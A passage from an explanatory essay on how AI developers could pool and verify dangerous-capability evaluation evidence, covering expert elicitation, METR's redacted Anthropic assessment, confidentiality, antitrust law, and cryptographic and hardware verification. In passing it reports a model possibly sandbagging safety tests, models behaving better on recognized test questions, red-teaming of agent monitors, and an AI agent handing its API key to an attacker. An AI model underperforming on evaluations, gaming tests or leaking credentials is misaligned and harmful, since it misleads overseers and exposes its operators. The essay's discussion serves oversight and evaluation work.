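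Kaur also shows why a high success rate for attacks proves little on its own. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is then 0.11 times as likely with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.67, so a failure is much weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. These rates are assumptions, because although a tester can measure how often one model breaks into practice networks, nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous in the real world on which to measure the same rate.

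For this reason, the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case used five categories in their main text, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", instead of likelihood ratios. They considered the ratios "highly subjective" and the pieces of evidence too closely related. They judged that the tests moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked such stealth in real use.

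These categories reflect uncertainty, but a group can't multiply them. If one developer takes "weak confirmation" of safety to mean a ratio of 0.5 and another takes it to mean 0.8, C's result leads to a joint estimate of 25% or 35%, depending on which ratio the group uses. A could also argue for a lower ratio on its own result by claiming that harmless models often break into seven networks. If it persuaded the group that the ratio was 1.5, the release would go ahead. But A would have to make that argument about a record everyone can read, and its rivals could apply the same reasoning to their own results.

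### Asking experts to convert test scores into probabilities

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to make this conversion explicit. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop malware and deploy it successfully against a large company. The assumed chance without AI was 25%. The experts then considered five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each puzzle, they estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

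With the models available at the time, the experts put the chance at 30–35%. With a model that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark, they put it at 40–65%. The range was wide mostly because two groups disagreed after seeing the same materials. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzle, which took the fastest human team five and a half hours, one group ended at 70–75% and the other at 38%. The first group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills, while the second thought real malware development was too messy for puzzles to be strong evidence about it. The first group's estimate implies that AI raises the chance by at least 45 percentage points, and the second's implies 13.

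Only seven experts in the study answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding them. Participants had 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt pushed to raise their estimates as the puzzles got harder. But more puzzles probably wouldn't have settled the disagreement, which was about what puzzles show. Murray and colleagues call this the "inference gap". They recommend tests closer to real harm, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

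*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns the pilot into a six-step method. Modelers choose scenarios, break each into parts such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose benchmarks as indicators, ask experts to map scores to each part, and run simulations to combine the answers. As a check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three.

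*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the method's first large application and covers nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, a ransomware scenario, nine experts each had to make about 50 estimates. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the baseline without it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could find exactly where they disagree.

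Estimates for biological weapons rest on less data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts have decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks must reason mostly about events that have never happened. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and a 1.5% risk if AI models reached certain test results. A developer whose model reaches those results could start from that fivefold increase, but won't soon be able to check it against actual outcomes.

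### Who should make the conversion

If each developer converts the pooled evidence into its own estimate, shading can return, but it does less damage. Suppose B and C each estimate 25%. Even if A reports zero, the average is 16.7% and the release stays blocked. Averaging is reasonable here because all three are interpreting the same evidence, like the two experts who saw the same flip. Using the median would remove A's influence entirely. This protection fails if B and C also want to publish, since all three can then shade in the same direction.

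A panel of outsiders doesn't share that interest, but its members influence each other. In the malware study, the experts in the second group agreed almost perfectly on 38%. Developers who had hired only that panel would have seen a confident answer and no sign that equally qualified people would say 70%. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case recommend that people assess evidence individually before discussing it, and Murray and colleagues require this. Using several separate panels would go further, because the differences between their estimates would show how much the result depends on who was asked.

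The panels need more than technical experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that a panel on biological risk include people who know biological weapons and people who work on defenses against them. General forecasters can help too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. The participants' forecasts of biological risk also converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, which could mean that evidence produces agreement or that people copy one another.

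Separate panels take a lot of work. The review of the Google DeepMind case took six people about four months of full-time work in total, and they had only published material. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested a less laborious option in which AI models play the experts, each with a different professional background. On the malware questions, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while a panel run on GPT-5.1 differed from the first human group by only 5 points. The AI panels also predicted published hacking scores well. But nobody can observe the true chance that criminals succeed, so the AI and human panels could agree and both be wrong.

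An AI panel can repeat its work whenever a developer adds a new result, which human experts can rarely do. But the opinions of five simulated experts are not independent. In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that switching the underlying model changed the estimates about twice as much as switching the simulated background did. After discussion, the differences between backgrounds almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.1 also rated the malware risk higher than GPT-5.1 did, so a developer could bias the joint estimate by choosing the model. A group of developers should pick several models from different companies before the evidence arrives and use all of them.

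For an irreversible release, three human panels working separately seem worth the expense, with AI panels as a check. The group should decide in advance what to do if the panels disagree. Otherwise, if two panels estimate 12% and one estimates 40%, the mean is 21% and the median is 12%, and each developer will argue for whichever figure suits it.

### Publishing evidence before verifying conclusions

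Everything so far assumes that the developers show each other their evidence in private. Cotra argues that they and their evaluators should publish as much of it as possible. She helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, but speaks for herself. Besides finding companies' safety claims too vague to verify, she points out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. So outside investigators should first produce more evidence by forming hypotheses and testing them, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the findings mean. She calls this evidence transparency and expects three benefits:

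- Companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. She says that private sharing between them has been tried and is very difficult, for social and legal reasons, so public reports are their main source.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from moving fast.
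- Everyone could see which evaluators do good work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones.

The second benefit matters most for the three developers. If all of them want to publish their weights, outsiders with the same evidence could still calculate the 25% estimate and object.

The case for verifying first is that published evidence can mislead if nobody has checked that it is genuine and complete, as happened with the antidepressant trials. If A published only its reassuring tests, thousands of outside scientists could analyze them correctly and still reach the wrong estimate. Verification also matters more when a release is worth billions, because the company has more reason to cheat.

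The review of Google DeepMind's safety case supports both sides. The reviewers could assess the case only because the company had published its argument and tests, which is what Cotra wants. The main claim didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition (for example, losses above $1 billion), and an auditor would have had nothing precise to verify. But the reviewers had only what the company chose to publish, and they couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed on the tests.

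The two views conflict less than they seem to, because someone can verify a record without verifying the conclusion drawn from it. An auditor can already confirm that the model that A tested broke into seven of the forty networks, and Cotra's approach also needs someone with access to vouch for such facts. Nobody can yet certify that the result has a ratio of 3, or that the risk is 25%. Groups can start verifying hacking claims now, because developers can state them precisely. For loss of control, they should check that the records are genuine and complete, publish what they can, and let several teams debate what the records mean.

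Publishing the evidence would not settle the disagreement, since the two groups in the malware study had the same materials and still ended more than 30 points apart. Cotra also accepts limits on what gets published, because evaluators have little time and companies redact trade secrets. METR's Hugging Face report described its methods but didn't include the prompts its investigators used. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can.

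## What sharing evidence costs in confidentiality

Companies redact evidence because a record that lets outsiders check a risk estimate also gives them other information they can use. A rival who reads the log of a hacking test learns how capable the model is, but may also work out how the developer trained it, when it will launch and how to repeat the attack. How much confidentiality a developer loses depends on what is in the record and who reads it.

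### What readers can learn from a record

Trade secrets include training methods and the existence of models that a company hasn't released. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research speed still described three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A competitor could use those dates to estimate how often Anthropic completes a new model.

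Disclosing some trade secrets would also speed up rivals. If a developer finds a way to get the same ability with half the computing power, a competitor who reads about it may save months of work. The developer loses part of its lead, and if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, the disclosure also increases the risk to everyone else.

Some technical content is hazardous no matter who owns it. In the example with forty practice networks, the transcripts of the 60 successful attempts are working instructions for breaking into similar networks. Other developers could get much the same information from their own models, but a criminal might learn a lot from the transcripts.

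Evidence about safeguards can help people get around them. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The details would help other developers, who may have the same weaknesses, but would also help an attacker until the company has fixed the vulnerabilities.

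Test questions become less useful once developers can train on them. Suppose a model breaks into 15% of the forty practice networks, and its developer then trains it on leaked solutions for ten of them. If it now always succeeds on those ten, its score rises to about 36%, although it may be no better at attacking real networks. A leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a hacking test, but may make it look safer than it is in a test of behavior, because a model that recognizes the questions can behave better than usual. The work of writing new tests often falls to the auditor.

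Customer data and legally privileged information are hard to share even with a trustworthy auditor. A company may have promised customers not to show their conversations to anyone, and under US law a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep that advice out of court. Anthropic withholds both kinds of information even from METR's embedded team.

| Information | Cost if rivals see it | Cost if an auditor sees it in confidence | Cost if the public sees it |
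|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | High | Low, unless the auditor leaks them | High, since rivals can read them too |
| Details that speed up development | High | Low, unless the auditor leaks them | High, and more developers benefit |
| Hazardous technical content | Moderate | Low | Very high |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Moderate | Low | High until the company repairs them |
| Test questions | High | Low | High and permanent |
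| Customer or privileged data | High | Moderate to high | High |

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, historical data on its training efficiency, training compute figures, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi, who quotes the report at length. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even to METR.

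METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines Anthropic's models' scores on many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

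METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck taking effect within 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

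METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR's own account, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, adds that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that this table, or explanations elsewhere in the text, accounts for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR's public summary and the comments on it by thezvi and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish indicate roughly where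 the line fell:

| Question | What the public can read | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | An estimate of about 2, a range of 1.3 to 3, and the index figure of 1.9 | More detailed estimates |
| What is causing it? | Mostly the use of AI in research, and not faster growth in training compute | Details of exactly what is driving the speedup |
| What might slow it down? | METR saw no significant bottleneck within 12 months, but isn't confident | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
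| What did METR see? | A summarized list | A detailed description of the data |

As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It said the report did not achieve evidence transparency, the standard that Cotra, who works at METR, argues for.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he said the details of what is driving the speedup were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

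The second reason is plausible but hard to test. A company could say the same of almost any valuable research secret, and in this case the public interest would require the same redactions as the company's commercial interest. The argument also applies only to publication. It gives no reason to withhold the full report from, for example, a regulator bound to secrecy, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it. He would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report.

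Anthropic had removed far less from some earlier reports. METR (2025) reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. The public version of the February 2026 Risk Report left out five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject. Evidence about sabotage mostly concerns how models behave, which a company can often describe without explaining how it built them. Evidence about research speed consists largely of the company's own research, so outsiders often need the same facts that rivals want.

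After Anthropic redacted the evidence, the public mostly received another bottom-line judgment, this time from METR. METR's judgment is still more useful than Anthropic's own. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, so it has less reason to prefer a low figure. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a less biased sender can credibly give a more precise report. METR also published a range and its main doubts, while Anthropic had said in its public risk report only that the speedup had not reached a factor of 2.

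But outsiders can't find METR's mistakes. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. This is the kind of evidence that other researchers could have helped with most.

An evaluator can recover some of the information lost to confidentiality by publishing what it believed before and after it saw the evidence. Suppose METR had put the chance of a doubling at 10% before its visit and 60% afterwards. Its odds would have risen from 1 to 9 to 6 to 4, so by its reckoning the hidden evidence has a likelihood ratio of 13.5. A reader who started at 5% could apply that ratio and arrive at about 42% without seeing the evidence, if they trusted METR to have weighed it well. METR did something similar in words when its report described how the evidence had changed its answers to questions about research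 speed that it had published in October. It also explained why a marked acceleration would have surprised it, which makes its conclusion more persuasive than the same conclusion from someone who had expected one.

### Who decides what to remove

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic's position toward some evaluators had apparently softened, and a week later it announced the METR team whose findings it cannot veto. Anthropic said that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions with evaluators.

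The two sides disagree partly because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so it matters a lot who decides what is confidential. For the embedded METR team, Anthropic has limited what it can treat as confidential to narrow categories defined in advance. But its announcement gave computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Assessing research speed depends heavily on both, so the embedded team's reports could also be heavily redacted.

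OpenAI's first agreements of this kind are more explicit about evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

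Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents a misheard remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI block facts that only its employees can supply, such as an objection that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Other developers can then treat the refusal as they would treat a withheld test result.

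The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. The parties discussed banning evaluators from working at two developers at once and having the developer's employees observe embedded teams. Observers might catch an evaluator copying files, but they wouldn't stop one from remembering an idea, and staff are unlikely to speak frankly about their employer in front of a colleague who is observing. A waiting period before evaluators move to another developer would address the fear more directly. Developers already run a similar risk whenever one of their own researchers leaves for a competitor.

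Secrecy rules can also discourage employees from giving evidence. OpenAI says the three researchers it fired in October violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes that. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a company that invites outside evaluators should tell its staff in writing what they may share, or cautious employees will share very little.

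### Evaluators as a point of leakage

An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to the people directly involved. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who are testing it can see its outputs. The policy also warns staff about less obvious leaks:

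- The title of a calendar entry can show up on the display outside a meeting room.
- Someone who confirms that METR has no access to one company's model may reveal, by elimination, whose model it does have.
- Someone who bets on a public prediction market about AI may give away inside knowledge.

These rules also limit what METR's staff can say about risk. They may not use non-public information to comment on a developer. Outside official communications, they should avoid blanket statements, such as saying that no developer is close to a certain ability. So a competitor can't learn informally from METR whether another company's model is more dangerous than its own.

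METR (2026) reported two security incidents from the spring. In one of them, a researcher with no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal cloud server in March. A flaw in the software, which the researcher had built with AI, silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential for using a developer's models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing and because the developer had donated the credits, so spending had no natural limit.

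In May a group of attackers, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to unreleased models, used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, which should have held only results for public models but also contained some sensitive data. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR took the service offline. The attackers had probed the same service, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the flaw or reached any non-public data.

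METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It regards both as near misses and has since hired a security lead, added monitoring and separated its public services from its internal systems. The exposed database did not contain METR's most sensitive category of information, which includes model architectures, training processes and internal incidents. Embedded teams may reduce this risk, since METR's staff at Anthropic use company laptops and don't have to copy as much to METR's own systems.

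Sending records to one auditor with ordinary security may be safer than exchanging them directly among rivals. Suppose six developers each have a record to share, and any organization has a 2% chance per year of having the records it holds stolen. If every developer sends its record to the other five, each record has about a 10% chance per year of leaking from a recipient. If all six send their records to one auditor, that chance is 2%, but a single theft exposes all six records. The auditor also becomes a more attractive target, so it would need better security than any one record would justify.

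### What the law lets companies redact

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was honest. But nobody has to approve redactions in advance, and these rules cover only documents that the law requires a company to publish. They don't entitle competitors to see an evaluation record.

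New York's legislature went further in the RAISE Act, as it first passed the bill in June 2025. Developers could redact the public copy of their safety protocol to protect trade secrets, public safety, or the privacy of employees and customers, but the state's attorney general and homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the original clause is not a reliable guide to what developers must do when the law takes effect in January 2027. Competitors could still copy the idea in a private agreement, with a redacted version for the members and a nearly complete one for an auditor they all accept.

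An agreement to share evaluation evidence would have to protect developers' trade secrets. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that sends training details to rivals without a confidentiality contract could lose the right to sue if one of them uses the information.

### Competition law

Sharing evidence directly with rivals also raises an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive business information can help companies reach or enforce such an agreement.

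In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. This meant information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Information about a jailbreak or a security flaw fits the first group well. The evaluation record of an unreleased model is harder to place, because it shows how capable a future product will be and perhaps when it will be released. Much of that problem would go away if an auditor received the records and passed on only the findings about risk.

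A joint decision to hold back a release is riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the law could treat a collective slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection. It requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the government in time is generally liable only for actual damages instead of triple. Research on a shared test might qualify, but a pact not to publish weights looks much less like research.

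Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust danger is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favor competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented any delay as a by-product of shared safety procedures. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and a European precedent. Carmakers worked together on technology for cleaner exhaust, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers would take a similar risk if they pooled evidence and then agreed not to exceed a common safety minimum.

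As of July 2026, the agencies had not replaced the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. They asked for public comments in February. One proposal was to protect research collaborations whose members hold less than 25% of the market. The leading AI developers together would presumably exceed that limit.

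Officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Companies can also ask the department whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Amodei has called for a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who fear that it would strengthen the largest developers.

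A narrower proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. By mid-September the proposal was part of the annual defense bill, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. In October, Holland & Knight still described legislative safe harbors as only a possibility. As described, the proposal would more clearly cover sharing hacking results than making a joint decision based on them. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

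Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. Developers that followed this advice could still share evidence about danger, but each would decide alone whether to release, so part of the unilateralist's curse would return. In the earlier example of four developers, acting on their honest average cut the chance of a harmful release from about 50% to about 2%. Suppose instead that they share all their evidence but decide separately, that the pooled evidence has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each developer adds its own error with the same standard deviation when interpreting it. At least one of them then makes the harmful release about 21% of the time, so sharing evidence without a joint decision would preserve about 60% of the reduction.

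## Checking evidence without revealing it

Developers can avoid some of the drawbacks of sharing evidence by using a machine, a mathematical proof or an outsider to check it. In the example of three developers deciding together whether to publish weights, A's model broke into seven of its forty practice networks. B and C want to be sure of that figure, but A doesn't want to show them its transcripts or model.

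### A trusted intermediary

In the simplest method, each developer sends its full evidence to an outside intermediary that all of them trust. The intermediary audits the records, combines the results and tells the group only the joint estimate. METR's pilot at four companies came close to this, although METR published findings about the industry, not an estimate for a joint decision.

Developers can learn about each other's evidence even from a single combined figure. Suppose the intermediary reports a joint estimate of 25%. The developers know they started from 10%, so they can calculate that the combined likelihood ratio is 3. A's own ratio is 3, so B's and C's must multiply to 1, though A can't tell whether both were neutral or one was worrying and the other reassuring. In a group of two, each developer would learn the other's ratio exactly. If the intermediary says only that the estimate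 is above the 15% limit, A learns just that B's and C's ratios multiply to more than about 0.53, but nobody in the group knows whether the estimate is 16% or 60%.

Unlike the technical methods, an intermediary can use judgment. It can notice that A and B used the same kind of puzzle and avoid counting the evidence twice. The group has to trust that judgment, but the intermediary can at least show where its conclusions depend on it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, it had the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review and sample data from earlier assessments. It tried to mark every place where this non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

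Developers can share different evidence with different audiences. METR's June 2025 note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* lists technical questions that a developer could answer. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about their training and what their models can do, including unreleased models. The note proposes tiers of disclosure, in which some information goes only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. For the hacking test, A might give a government institute the transcripts of successful break-ins, outside researchers the task descriptions and scores, and B and C the intermediary's finding.

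METR's note acknowledges that developers might leak competitive information and might avoid discovering risks. Tiers mainly help prevent leaks. A developer that expects a government to block its release if it finds risks still has a reason not to look for them, even if its rivals would never see the results.

The main way developer A can still mislead the intermediary is by leaving out evidence. If A ran a second test with a worse result and doesn't report it, the intermediary will get the wrong answer even though it combines the evidence correctly. After its pilot, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor as well as to the public.

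### Committing to a record without showing it

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same file gets the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to find two different files with the same string.

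Before testing, A can write down its test plan, calculate the plan's hash and send the hash to B and C. If they later challenge the result, A gives the plan to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If A raised its limit from eight networks to ten after seeing the results, the two hashes won't match.

The file must also be hard to guess. If A hashed only the words "7 of 40", B could hash all 41 possible results and see which one matched. A prevents this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping the number secret until it reveals the file.

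A can also commit to all 400 transcripts and later reveal one without showing the others. It hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one string is left. To prove that a transcript belongs to the set, A reveals it along with at most nine hashes, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the final string. The auditor can choose which transcripts to read after A has committed to all of them, so A can't replace the embarrassing ones.

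Hashing takes very little computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies it to the calculations inside a model. The company running the model commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals a few of them for checking. With Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a cryptographic proof of the same calculation. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it assumes that different models produce clearly different intermediate values.

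A commitment also shows the others that the test record exists. Once A has committed to the record, it can still refuse to open it, but the others can't mistake A for a developer that never ran the test, as they could with a silent developer in Dye's model.

Commitments work only if the group counts them, because A could send ten hashes for ten runs of the same test and later open only the most reassuring. The group should therefore require a separate commitment for every run and treat any unopened one as a sign of a bad result. Even then, it won't learn of a run that A never committed to. Committing to a plan in advance also doesn't fix a weak test, such as one that gives the model only five minutes per network.

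A commitment to the model itself is especially useful when A plans to release the weights. If A hashes the weights before the test and the auditor confirms that the tested model has that hash, anyone can check the published weights against it. This check would almost certainly reveal a substitution, but only after the release. The auditor could catch it before then by checking the files just before publication.

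### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. This is called a trusted execution environment. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using it to test AI models without exposing either the model or the test data. A hacking test could work like this:

1. A supplies its weights in encrypted form. An auditor does the same with the practice networks and the scoring program.
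2. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A and the auditor check the signature before they release their decryption keys.
3. The test runs without A seeing the tasks or the auditor seeing the weights.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test.

B and C can check the statement themselves. Since A never sees the tasks, it can't train its model on them, and the auditor can reuse them. The hardware also protects the practice networks and the scoring program, so A can't secretly make the networks harder to break into.

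Confidential computing adds little computation compared with cryptographic proof because the processor does the ordinary calculation and mainly has to encrypt what goes in and out. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to improve the security of model weights and users' data.

*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method requires trust in the chip maker. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, this includes trusting the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Song adds that attestation on confidential-computing GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That would be a problem for a group whose members run their models on different hardware.

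According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA does not claim that its H100 is protected against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more for A than for an ordinary cloud customer, because A would normally own the machine and have the motive and time to tamper with it. The group could run the test in a data center that none of its members controls.

A signed score can also hide too much. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a sealed test that returned only one figure would have hidden this from everyone. The group should therefore agree to have the program report the score under several rules for counting cheating, along with the number of refusals and attempts that ran out of time.

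### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For AI models, the statement is that the model behind a published commitment produced a given output from a given input.

These proofs are useful because checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose A claims to have multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers and shows the result. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 1,000 numbers, which takes about three million, and a wrong result will almost certainly give a mismatch. Running a language model consists largely of such table multiplications. Modern proof systems use similar but more elaborate random checks, and add random masks so that the checker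 learns nothing about the weights.

Until recently these systems could handle only small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in less than 25 seconds. zkLLM, published in 2024, handled models with 13 billion parameters. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), proving a language model's output in this way was still thousands of times slower than running the model.

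Anthropic announced FlashProve in November 2026 in the post *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. A proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Before the first proof, the developer needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. On each GPU, proving takes about 72 times as long as ordinary processing, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested.

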